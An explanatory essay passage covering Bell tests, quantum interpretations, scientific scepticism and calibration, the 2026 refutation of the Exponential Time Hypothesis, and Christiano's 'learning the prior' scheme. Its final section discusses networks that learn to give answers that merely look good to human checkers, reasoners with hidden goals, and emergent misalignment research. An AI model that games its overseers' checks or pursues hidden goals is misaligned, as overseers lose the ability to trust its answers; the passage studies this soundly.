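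Two laboratories, A and B, each receive one particle from a pair. Each laboratory chooses at random between two measurements, numbered 0 and 1, and each measurement gives either +1 or −1. Suppose that both parts of the intuition are true. The particle at A then arrives with two values, x₀ and x₁, which are the results it would give for each measurement. The particle at B arrives with y₀ and y₁. By locality, A's values do not depend on which measurement B chooses, or B's on A's. Now combine the four values as follows:

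x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁)

If y₀ and y₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Since x₀ and x₁ are each +1 or −1, the whole expression is always +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2.

Nobody can measure all four values on one pair, because each laboratory makes only one measurement per particle. But the experimenters can average each product over the trials in which they happened to choose those two measurements. Writing E(a, b) for the average product when A makes measurement a and B makes measurement b, the limit becomes

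S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1) ≤ 2

This last step assumes that the choice of measurements is independent of the values the particles carry. Otherwise the pairs in each group might not be typical of the rest.

The same limit can be expressed as a success rate. A trial succeeds if the product is +1, except when both laboratories make measurement 1, in which case it succeeds if the product is −1. Any set of four values that succeeds for three of the four combinations must fail for the fourth, so the average success rate is at most 75 per cent, which corresponds to S = 2.

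Quantum mechanics predicts a higher score for certain pairs of electrons. Electrons have a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives one of two results, labelled +1 and −1. Physicists can prepare two electrons in an entangled state, a joint state that cannot be described as a separate state for each electron. In the entangled state used here, the two results are always opposite if both laboratories measure along the same direction. If their directions differ by an angle θ, the average product of the two results is −cos θ. Suppose A measures at 0 or 90 degrees and B at 225 or 135 degrees.

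| A's direction | B's direction | Angle between them | Predicted average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 |
| 0° | 135° | 135° | +0.707 |
| 90° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 |
| 90° | 135° | 45° | −0.707 |

Subtracting the last row from the sum of the others gives S = 2√2, or about 2.83, which corresponds to a success rate of about 85 per cent. The mathematician Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can give a higher value.

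Gloves could produce the perfectly opposite results at equal angles that popular accounts often present as the mystery, so only the intermediate angles distinguish the two hypotheses. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) describes simple local models, which Bell built, that give opposite results whenever the directions match. In these models the average product changes linearly with the angle, so it is −0.5 at 45 degrees and +0.5 at 135 degrees, and S is exactly 2.

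### Testing the limit

Stuart Freedman and Clauser published the first test in 1972, using pairs of photons, the particles of light. After 200 hours of measurement, their result exceeded the limit by 6.5 standard deviations. A year later Holt and Francis Pipkin reported a result within the limit, nearly four standard deviations from the quantum prediction. Clauser repeated their experiment and got the result quantum mechanics predicts. He suggested that stress in a glass bulb had distorted their measurements. By 1982 Alain Aspect's group in France had exceeded the limit by 40 standard deviations.

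Someone committed to the intuition could still explain all of this. In most of these experiments, a signal could have passed between the two sides in time to affect the results, which physicists call the locality loophole. The detectors also missed most of the photons, so experimenters had to assume that the ones they caught were typical. This left a detection loophole. Philip Pearle had shown in 1970 that a local theory could agree with quantum mechanics for the detected pairs if the particles' hidden values also determined whether a detector registered them. More trials with the same detectors could not rule this out, just as more correct guesses could not help Mrs Stewart's case while cheating explained them equally well.

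*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) describes a single experiment at Delft in the Netherlands that closed both loopholes. Two laboratories each held a single electron trapped in a diamond. Each electron emitted a photon, which travelled through optical fibre to a third laboratory between the other two. When detectors there registered the two photons in a particular pattern, the electrons became entangled, although they had never been near each other. The pattern also signalled that a trial was ready, which happened only a few times an hour.

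The group counted a result from every trial that was ready, which closed the detection loophole. They also closed the locality loophole, because no signal at or below the speed of light could carry one laboratory's choice of measurement to the other before the other finished its reading. The laboratories were 1,280 metres apart, which light takes 4.27 microseconds to cross, and each laboratory chose its measurement with a fast random number generator and finished reading the electron in about 4.2 microseconds.

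In 245 trials over 220 hours of measurement, the group found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. They had expected about 2.30 rather than 2.83 because their equipment was imperfect. Under a local theory with definite values, the probability of a result at least this far above 2 is at most 3.9 per cent, even if the devices' behaviour could depend on earlier trials.

That is not much evidence by itself. The trials succeeded 196 times out of 245, or 80 per cent. Compare a local theory that succeeds as often as possible, 75 per cent of the time, with the 78.75 per cent that corresponds to the group's own forecast:

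Bayes factor = (0.7875/0.75)¹⁹⁶ × (0.2125/0.25)⁴⁹ ≈ 5

After this experiment, a sceptic who began at a million to one against quantum mechanics would still be at about 200,000 to one. The experiment mattered because its result was hard to explain away. Much stronger evidence soon followed. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports a second run at Delft and notes that two other groups had broken a related limit with photons less than three months after the first. If a local theory were true, the probabilities of results like those in the photon experiments would be about 2 in 10 million and 3 in 10³¹. In 2022 Aspect, Clauser and the Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize for their experiments with entangled photons.

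### Determinism after Bell

The tests refute the combination Einstein wanted, but they do not show which part of it is false. Giving up definite values is not enough to preserve locality, at least in Bell's sense. If the particles carry only probabilities, and chance decides each result separately in each laboratory, the four quantities in the derivation become averages between −1 and +1, and S still cannot exceed 2. In *What Bell Did*, Maudlin (2014) argues that people still misunderstand Bell's theorem because they fail to appreciate the 1935 argument, which derived definite values from locality instead of assuming them. Other physicists and philosophers disagree and maintain that the theorem needs a separate assumption of realism, though they define realism in different ways.

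Bell's notion of locality bans signals faster than light and also requires a correlation between distant events to have a cause, either in one of the events or in their shared past. Someone can therefore accept the ban but deny that every correlation needs such a cause. The proof also assumes that each measurement has a single result, and that the choice of measurement is independent of the particles. If some earlier event fixed both the particles' values and the random numbers, a local theory could produce any score. Hensen and colleagues accept that no experiment can exclude every theory of this kind.

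Two well-developed deterministic theories fit the results, so the results do not establish that nature is indeterministic. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm revived Louis de Broglie's idea that a particle always has a definite position and a wave guides it along a definite path. Outcomes look random because nobody can know the starting positions exactly. Bohm's theory gives up locality, since the setting of one instrument can immediately affect the result at a distant one, although nobody can use the effect to send a message. It also does not restore every definite value, because the result of a spin measurement depends partly on how the apparatus is arranged and does not simply reveal a property the electron already had.

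In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed what physicists now call the many-worlds interpretation. In this interpretation, Schrödinger's equation always holds, and when a measurement has several possible results, all of them occur, each in its own branch of the universe. Bell's theorem does not apply because there is no single result. The process is deterministic, but an observer sees only one branch and cannot predict which. Critics ask what it means for a result to have a probability of 36 per cent if it is certain to occur somewhere.

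In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a theorem that physicists took as proof that no hidden values lie beneath the quantum description. Bohm's theory, which has such values, was a working counterexample, and Bell later argued that von Neumann had relied on an assumption with no physical justification. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, warn against a similar mistake about Bell tests. Physicists can use these tests to generate numbers with what some call "absolute randomness", but such randomness is compatible with underlying determinism. The term means that no one could predict the numbers better than quantum mechanics does unless they could signal faster than light.

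Bohm's theory, many worlds and the standard theory make the same predictions for practically every experiment. The Bayes factor between them is one for those experiments, so the results leave each physicist's prior odds unchanged. A survey published by the journal Nature in July 2025 shows how much these odds differ among physicists. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of the Nature article, reports that Nature wrote to more than 15,000 researchers and received just over 1,100 responses.

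| Favoured interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen (measurement gives a definite result, and asking what was there before has little or no meaning) | 36% |
| Epistemic (the wave function describes information, not reality) | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse (the wave sometimes shrinks to one outcome by itself) | 4% |

Only 24 per cent thought that their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others regarded it as adequate or as a useful tool. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited replied, so the percentages may not represent the profession. Copenhagen was least popular, at 20 per cent, among people who had researched the foundations or philosophy of the subject. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found diverse views in every generation. The physicist Renato Renner, who works on these questions,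 described the choice between interpretations as "a very deeply emotional thing".

Experiments may still distinguish between some of the interpretations. Spontaneous-collapse theories alter Schrödinger's equation, so they predict slightly different results from standard quantum mechanics. In 2025, a group studying how particles tunnel through barriers argued that the speeds it measured contradict Bohm's theory.

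### Why physicists accepted the theory so quickly

Heisenberg's first paper on matrix mechanics appeared in September 1925. By early November Pauli had used the theory to derive the colours of light that hydrogen emits, a result described in *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016). The wavelengths of the visible lines follow a formula that the Swiss mathematician Johann Balmer had found by trial in 1885:

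λ = 364.5 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, 6

For n = 3 it gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Pauli also calculated how an electric field shifts the lines. Niels Bohr announced the success in Nature on 5 December, six weeks before Pauli submitted his paper.

Physicists could check these numbers against measurements that had been in print for years. Suppose a theory correctly predicts the wavelength of a spectral line to one part in a thousand, while its rival allows any value in a range as wide as the wavelength itself. The Bayes factor from that line is about a thousand. A second, independent line predicted equally well would raise it to a million, enough to bring a sceptic who started at a million to one against the theory to even odds. Overcoming a low prior p takes about log₂(1/p) bits of evidence in both physics and geology, but a table of spectral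 lines can supply them in an afternoon.

Bohr's 1913 model of the atom and the new quantum theory both yielded Balmer's formula for hydrogen, so hydrogen alone was no reason to prefer the new theory. But Bohr's model failed for atoms with two electrons, such as helium, and in 1927 Heisenberg used Schrödinger's equation to find an approximate solution for helium. Daniel Kleppner and Roman Jackiw's *One Hundred Years of Quantum Physics* calls what followed a "scientific gold rush" and describes the foundations as essentially complete by 1928.

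The two versions of the theory also agreed. *Wolfgang Pauli and Modern Physics* (2008) discusses an April 1926 letter in which Pauli told his colleague Pascual Jordan that Schrödinger's waves and Heisenberg's tables always give the same energies. This mattered because many physicists found the tables hard to work with. According to *Schrodinger's Wave Mechanics* (2026), they welcomed Schrödinger's equation with relief, partly because it was visual and used familiar mathematics. Intuition therefore helped one version of the theory spread, even though physicists soon gave its waves a meaning that Schrödinger disliked. Heisenberg recalled him saying that he regretted working on the subject at all if "this damned quantum jumping" was here to stay.

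Physicists could calculate a spectral line without deciding whether nature is indeterministic, whereas geologists had to believe that continents had moved in order to use continental drift. Even Schrödinger could use his equation while disliking quantum jumps. Chance in atoms was also less shocking to specialists than to the public. Neumaier quotes physicists discussing the probabilities of atomic jumps as early as 1924, and by November 1926 the British physicist Ralph Fowler was already using Born's interpretation in a paper.

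The availability of precise tests seems to explain the rapid acceptance of quantum mechanics better than the youth of its founders, which Kleppner and Jackiw stress. In 1925 Pauli was 25, Heisenberg 24, and Jordan and the British physicist Paul Dirac 23, but Born was 43 when he proposed his rule and Schrödinger was 38 when he published his equation. Age also cannot explain why so many other physicists adopted the theory within three years. The history of continental drift fits the same explanation. Geologists had few comparably precise tests until the magnetic surveys of the 1960s, and most of them then changed their minds within a few years.

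Physicists were far slower to test the assumption of definite values. Einstein and his two colleagues raised the question in 1935, but neither they nor their critics noticed that a local theory with definite values must predict different results from quantum mechanics. Until Bell's paper in 1964, it therefore seemed that no experiment could settle the dispute. Even then, only a handful of physicists and philosophers took much interest before Aspect's experiments, and much of their discussion appeared in a mimeographed newsletter, *Epistemological Letters*.

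## Whether the sceptics were reasonable

Continental drift, germ theory and quantum mechanics are famous because they turned out to be right. In a collection of ridiculed ideas that later proved right, the sceptics were wrong every time, however good their judgement was in general. Judging whether they were unreasonable also requires looking at the strange ideas that sceptics correctly rejected, which people mostly forget.

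### Selection and hindsight

Yudkowsky claims in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic predicted the future worse than maximum entropy, which spreads probability evenly over the possible outcomes. If so, people who dismissed ideas as absurd would have done better to admit that they didn't know.

A reader replied that this is surely true of things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but that these are "a highly self-selected sample". The reader expected the heuristic to beat maximum entropy comfortably over all the predictions people made in 1900, and recalled a list of predictions from that year, perhaps half of which had come close. The list is weaker support than it seems, because it shows how often published forecasts came true but not how absurd they had sounded.

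People study a selected set of cases, and hindsight affects how they judge them. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how probable each of four outcomes was. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Others were told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among students not told the result. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still favoured the one they had read about.

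Someone who grew up with plate tectonics probably does the same with Wegener. To that person, the matching coastlines look like stronger evidence than they did in 1924, and Jeffreys's calculation looks more obviously irrelevant.

### Strange claims that were false

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new radiation, N-rays, that made a faint spark look slightly brighter. X-rays had been discovered only eight years earlier, so another invisible ray did not seem absurd. About a hundred scientists and doctors wrote some 300 papers on N-rays, and dozens of people said they had seen the effect. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, he secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays out, and the experimenters went on reporting the same readings.

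In the 1960s the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very thin glass tubes became a thick fluid, later called polywater, that froze far below 0 °C. Several hundred papers followed, and some proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer. The American chemist Denis Rousseau then showed that the fluid's infrared spectrum closely resembled that of his own sweat, and in 1973 Deryagin conceded that impurities explained the results.

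The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in March 1989 that a palladium electrode in a jar of heavy water gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Producing that much heat by the known kind of fusion would have released enough neutrons to kill them, but they had detected very few. Several large laboratories failed to reproduce the heat, and by November a panel of the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence for a new nuclear process.

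In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result, based on about 15,000 detected neutrinos, was six standard deviations from zero. A second run with much shorter pulses produced the same result because it used the same timing system, which had a badly connected optical fibre. A neighbouring experiment with its own clock found no effect. Evidence from 1987 also counted against the claim. Neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light years away had reached the Earth within hours of its light, but at OPERA's excess speed they would have arrived about four years early.

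Critics of cold fusion pointed to the absence of the expected neutrons, and critics of continental drift pointed to the absence of a known force that could move continents. Physicists had measured the products of fusion many times, so they had good reason to expect neutrons if fusion was making the heat. Jeffreys had no comparable reason to think he knew every force inside the Earth. Someone could have seen this difference before either dispute was settled, and it is a better reason to criticise Jeffreys than the fact that he was wrong.

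### Calibration

A person's probabilities are calibrated if things happen as often as the person says they will. For example, about one in ten of the claims that a calibrated person considers 10 per cent likely turn out to be true. Calibration is a property of a whole set of judgements, so a single failure cannot show that someone is poorly calibrated.

If scientists propose a thousand strange hypotheses and five are true, anyone who cannot yet tell them apart should give each a probability of 0.5 per cent. That prior is exactly right, but anyone who holds it will at first "reject" all five true hypotheses. A historian who later writes about those five will report that scientists dismissed every one.

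Log loss, the measure used earlier for the cost of a low prior, shows how selection can reverse the verdict.

| Probability given to each hypothesis | Loss on the 5 true ones | Loss on the 995 false ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 5 bits | 995 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 0.5% | 38.2 bits | 7.2 bits | 45.4 bits |
| One in a million | 99.7 bits | 0.001 bits | 99.7 bits |

The calibrated sceptic does far worse on the five ideas that proved true alone than someone who says "I don't know" (maximum entropy), which is the pattern Yudkowsky describes. Over all thousand ideas, though, the sceptic does 22 times better. Even someone who gives every strange idea a one-in-a-million chance beats maximum entropy, and would do so as long as fewer than about one in twenty of the ideas were true.

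But extreme scepticism can also reduce accuracy, and another reader of Yudkowsky's essay made this point with a milder example. If "absurd" means a probability of 1 per cent, and one absurd claim in ten is true, then saying 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent lowers accuracy by a factor of ten on the true claim and raises it by a factor of only about 2.4 on the nine false claims combined.

How a calibrated sceptic responds to evidence matters as much as the starting figure. Suppose every true hypothesis passes a certain test, and one false hypothesis in a hundred passes by accident. About fifteen of the thousand pass, five of them true, so each hypothesis that passes should now have a probability of about a third. If it also passes a second, independent test that is equally strict, the probability rises to 98 per cent, and a sceptic who still says 0.5 per cent is no longer calibrated.

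Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. A better-informed sceptic could sort the thousand hypotheses into a promising hundred containing four true ones, and nine hundred containing one. That sceptic would give each hypothesis in the first group a 4 per cent chance of being true, and each in the second 0.11 per cent. A sceptic who gave all thousand 0.5 per cent would be calibrated too, but would lose 45.4 bits instead of 35.5. The figure of five in a thousand is invented, and nobody has a list of all the strange hypotheses that scientists have proposed. Researchers have instead studied how experts sort new work.

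### How experts treat new ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals among 142 expert reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialities. An earlier version of the paper put the novelty penalty at 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty. Because assignment was random, it is hard to explain the pattern by who reviewed what. The experiment cannot show that the penalty was a mistake, because lower scores may be correct if novel projects fail more often.

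*Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) compared the judgements of editors and reviewers with later citations. It followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, which accepted 62. Other journals published most of the rest, bringing the total published to 808. Papers that reviewers had scored higher received more citations, and papers that editors had rejected without review received fewer. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

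That last result is less surprising than it looks. If the journals had picked their 62 papers from the 808 at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time. The experts could evidently sort ordinary papers from weak ones, but they showed no sign of doing better than chance at identifying the very best. Fourteen papers are too few to conclude much more.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles published in 2001 and indexed in the Web of Science, a citation database. They called a paper novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely pairings. About 11 per cent of papers made at least one new combination. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 per cent over about fifteen years, but less likely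 over the first three. Their citation counts also varied more, with more failures as well as more successes, and their extra citations came mainly from other fields. A committee that judges work by its early citations would therefore undervalue novel papers that later become highly cited.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the saying in its title, which is attributed to the physicist Max Planck. It compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers with similar fields whose leaders lived. After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field. Publications by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8 per cent, and the additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been in a position to block outsiders directly through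 journals or grants, so outsiders may have stayed away because they expected a poor reception. Like an experiment that nobody runs, this would leave no rejected paper for a historian to find.

These studies support the suspicion that experts rate unfamiliar work lower, by a modest amount on average. However, they measure success in citations, and a paper can be cited heavily even if its claims are wrong, as Fleischmann and Pons's paper on cold fusion has been. They also measure unfamiliarity by unusual combinations of journals or keywords, which need not seem absurd to anyone.

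### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theoretical computer scientists have publicly recorded their opinions on questions that have definite answers, and in late 2026 AI systems answered several of these questions. One concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about n variables that can each be true or false. The puzzle is a list of three-variable clauses, such as "x is true or y is true or z is false", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

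Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. In *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview Peterman conducted before the question was settled, Ryan Williams described a simple improvement. Three variables have eight possible settings, and a clause rules out one of them. A program that picks a clause, tries the other seven settings and repeats the process on what remains needs about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.91ⁿ. For 60 variables, this is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps instead of 10¹⁸. Cleverer methods lower the base further, but all those found by then were still exponential.

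In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum. Under a stronger version, SETH, which covers clauses of any fixed length k, no algorithm can stay much faster than 2ⁿ steps as k grows. SETH implies ETH, so anyone consistent must think ETH at least as probable as SETH.

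Researchers used both hypotheses to show that other problems were hard, but their opinions of the hypotheses varied. Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch are computer scientists who write the blog Computational Complexity. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow said that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Gasarch drafted a note in about 2024 that called ETH "widely believed", and published it unchanged, after the refutation, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were that many people had failed to find a better algorithm and that, in his opinion, there wasn't one. But the abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* reported no consensus on either hypothesis, and Impagliazzo used to remind Williams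 that he and his colleagues had deliberately called SETH a hypothesis rather than a conjecture.

ETH is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the constant c that ETH requires does not exist. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the announcement included a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and two researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

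Computer scientists were right about the formulas they had experience with. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The pattern they had observed therefore held for every formula anyone could test. ETH extended it to formulas of unlimited size, as people extend what they know about everyday motion to planets or atoms.

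### Scoring the forecasts

In a 2018 essay, *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, Williams had given ETH a probability of 70 per cent and SETH 25 per cent, and warned that the figures were not rigorous. Since SETH implies ETH, this meant 25 per cent for both being true, 45 per cent for ETH alone and 30 per cent for neither. Neither was true, so his log loss was log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. A uniform guess over the three possibilities would have lost 1.58 bits, so one of the field's leading experts, who was more sceptical of the accepted view than most, did slightly worse on this question than someone who knew nothing. A colleague who had given ETH 95 per cent would have lost 4.3 bits.

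A single score like this is very little evidence of calibration, because events with a probability of 30 per cent should happen three times in ten. Williams's best-known estimate cannot be scored yet. He gave 80 per cent to P ≠ NP, the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. The question was still open as of 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). If P ≠ NP is proved, Williams's penalty will be 0.32 bits. Fortnow's will be almost zero, since he thought that Williams's 20 per cent for the opposite was "nearly 20% too high".

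Fortnow raised the selection objection in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018). Some colleagues had argued that past surprises in the field made P = NP believable. He replied that they were ignoring the vast majority of theorems, which had turned out as expected, and compared them to someone who expects to win a lottery because other people have won. He added that there had been no surprise on the same scale since the early 1990s.

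Williams told Peterman that people keep finding algorithms faster than anyone thought possible, whereas a proof that a problem is hard nearly always confirms what everyone believed. When he himself found that any computation taking T steps can run in about √T units of memory, far less than theorists had conjectured, he assumed for a long time that there was a mistake. One colleague he asked for help did not read past the abstract.

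The other results of autumn 2026 mostly follow the pattern he described. Gasarch scored himself one out of four on his favourite assumptions, the first four in this table. The Unique Games proof was among hundreds that OpenAI released on 6 October, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The fifth entry is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself.

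| What researchers expected | Outcome |
|---|---|
| ETH: 3-SAT takes exponential time | False |
| 3SUM: finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False, n^1.9992 is enough |
| APSP: finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps | False, n^2.9995 is enough for whole-number distances |
| Unique Games Conjecture: certain puzzles are hard even to solve approximately | True |
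| VP ≠ VNP: some polynomials have no short recipe of additions and multiplications | True |

Professional judgement failed in three of the five cases, but only by tiny margins. For example, ignoring constant factors, a list would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers before the new method for 3SUM halved the work.

Although people recorded their beliefs in advance, this sample has its own selection problem. As Fortnow pointed out in 2018, one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, but showing that it is hard requires ruling out infinitely many algorithms. False assumptions of hardness are therefore likely to be settled first, while true ones stay open and don't count in anyone's favour. A proof of ETH, for example, would also have proved P ≠ NP. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, lecture slides from about 2014, Williams said that he believed SETH was false and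 that most of his colleagues disagreed. He joked that he had no chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime.

His disbelief was useful long before anyone could judge whether it was right. In 2003 he tried to refute SETH by turning logic puzzles into a search for triangles in a network. The attempt failed, but it gave him a faster algorithm for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the two parts. Another failed approach in 2010 led him to solve a notorious open problem about the limits of simple circuits. He told Peterman that whether SETH was true had become almost irrelevant to him, because believing it false gave him good ideas.

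## Proposals to score an AI's hypotheses by human plausibility

In 2020 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed building human judgements of plausibility into machine learning, despite their mixed record. Every learning system has a prior, even if nobody chose it. Christiano argued that a neural network's implicit prior is worse than a thoughtful person's.

### The prior in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Usually many different settings would fit about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the network's design and on details of the procedure, such as whether it keeps the weights small. Researchers call the tendencies to reach some settings rather than others inductive biases. They act as a prior because they determine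 which rule the network learns when several fit the data equally well, but they don't represent anyone's considered opinion.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos happens to be on snow, but some huskies in the photos that the network must label later are on grass. The labelled photos fit both the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog and the rule that a photo shows a husky if its bottom half has a lot of white pixels. People who know nothing about huskies would choose the first rule, because they expect the name of a breed to describe the dog and not the background. An ordinary network's inductive biases probably don't favour the first rule, and a network that learns the second will mislabel a husky on grass.

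Anyone who looks at the photo can see that mistake. Christiano was more concerned about questions whose answers people cannot check, such as the distant consequences of a plan. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains that a network trained on human-checked answers might learn to give accurate answers or whatever answers look best to the people checking. The second policy may be simpler, since it covers only what people can verify. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, told AXRP podcast host Filan (2021) that errors in the training data make this worse. A system that models the people who label the data can reproduce their errors, so it fits the data better than a system that models only the world.

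Christiano also feared that training might find a program that has some unrelated goal and predicts well only while good predictions serve that goal. To explain how a poor prior could lead there, he imagined a programming language in which every character has to be typed ten times. A program of 10,000 characters would take 100,000. But a programmer could write a 1,000-character translator for a better language, which would take 10,000 characters with the repetition, and then write the program in that language, for a total of 20,000. A simplicity prior would therefore favour the version with the translator. Christiano argued that a system with a poor prior might likewise learn about the world indirectly, by finding a reasoner with a better prior and relying on its predictions, and that reasoner could have goals of its own.

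He said it was unclear how serious these problems would be in practice. Later experiments support the more modest claim that inductive biases can produce unwanted generalisations. Language models trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if the training includes an extra penalty, but that the general misbehaviour fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances. This is evidence about which rules models tend to learn, but it doesn't show that training produces reasoners with hidden goals.

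### Learning the prior step by step

A person could study a few labelled examples and then answer the new questions without any machine learning, but nobody can study billions. Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) therefore proposes searching for a text, Z, that contains the lessons of the data, so that people can read Z instead. In the husky example, Z is a guidebook to dog breeds.

Let D be the labelled examples, each an input x with its correct label y, such as a photo and the word "husky". Let D* be the new inputs, which have no labels and may differ systematically from D. Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives to Z before seeing D, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person gives to label y for input x, assuming everything in Z is true. The scheme has five steps.

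1. People judge how plausible different guidebooks are. Since they would struggle to state a probability outright, they compare guidebooks in pairs. A network learns from these comparisons to estimate Prior(Z).
2. People look at one photo at a time together with a guidebook, and judge how likely each label is if the guidebook is right. A second network, f, learns to imitate them, so f(y | x, Z) is its estimate of P(y | x, Z).
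3. A computer searches for the guidebook with the highest score, using the two networks in place of people. As the search reaches new kinds of guidebook, people judge some of those too, and engineers retrain the networks.
4. People use the winning guidebook, Z*, to label a random sample of photos from D*.
5. A network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of D*.

The score in the third step is

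log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where Σ means adding up the terms for every pair (x, y) in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, and as with the chemist's six experiments, it assumes that the labels are independent once Z is given. Engineers train f only to imitate people, not to get the labels right, so a fact about dogs can raise the score only if it is written in Z.

Suppose D contains 40 photos and there are two candidate guidebooks. Z₁ says that huskies are wolf-like dogs, and Z₂ says that husky photos are snowy. People give Z₁ a prior of 1 in 100 and Z₂ a prior of 1 in 100,000. Given Z₁, they assign each correct label a probability of 90 per cent, because some other breeds also look like wolves. Given Z₂, they assign it 95 per cent, because snow is easy to spot.

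| | Z₁: wolf-like dog | Z₂: snowy photo |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ Prior(Z) | −6.64 | −16.61 |
| Sum of log₂ f over 40 photos | −6.08 | −2.96 |
| Score | −12.72 | −19.57 |

Z₂ fits the data better, but Z₁ is ahead by 6.85 bits, or odds of about 115 to one. The prior gives Z₁ a fixed lead of about 10 bits, while each snowy photo gives Z₂ 0.08 bits, so Z₂ would be ahead with 128 photos of this kind. A single labelled photo of a husky on grass could favour Z₁ by over 4 bits, cancelling Z₂'s gains from more than fifty snowy photos, because someone using Z₂ might give the correct label a probability of only 5 per cent. The human prior therefore matters most when the data are scarce or all alike, and it would count just as heavily against a true rule that people found odd.

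A reader asked Christiano whether this only moves the problem, since networks still have to imitate the people. He replied that each network works on inputs drawn at random from the same pool it learned from. People make the step from snow to grass when they apply the guidebook to new photos.

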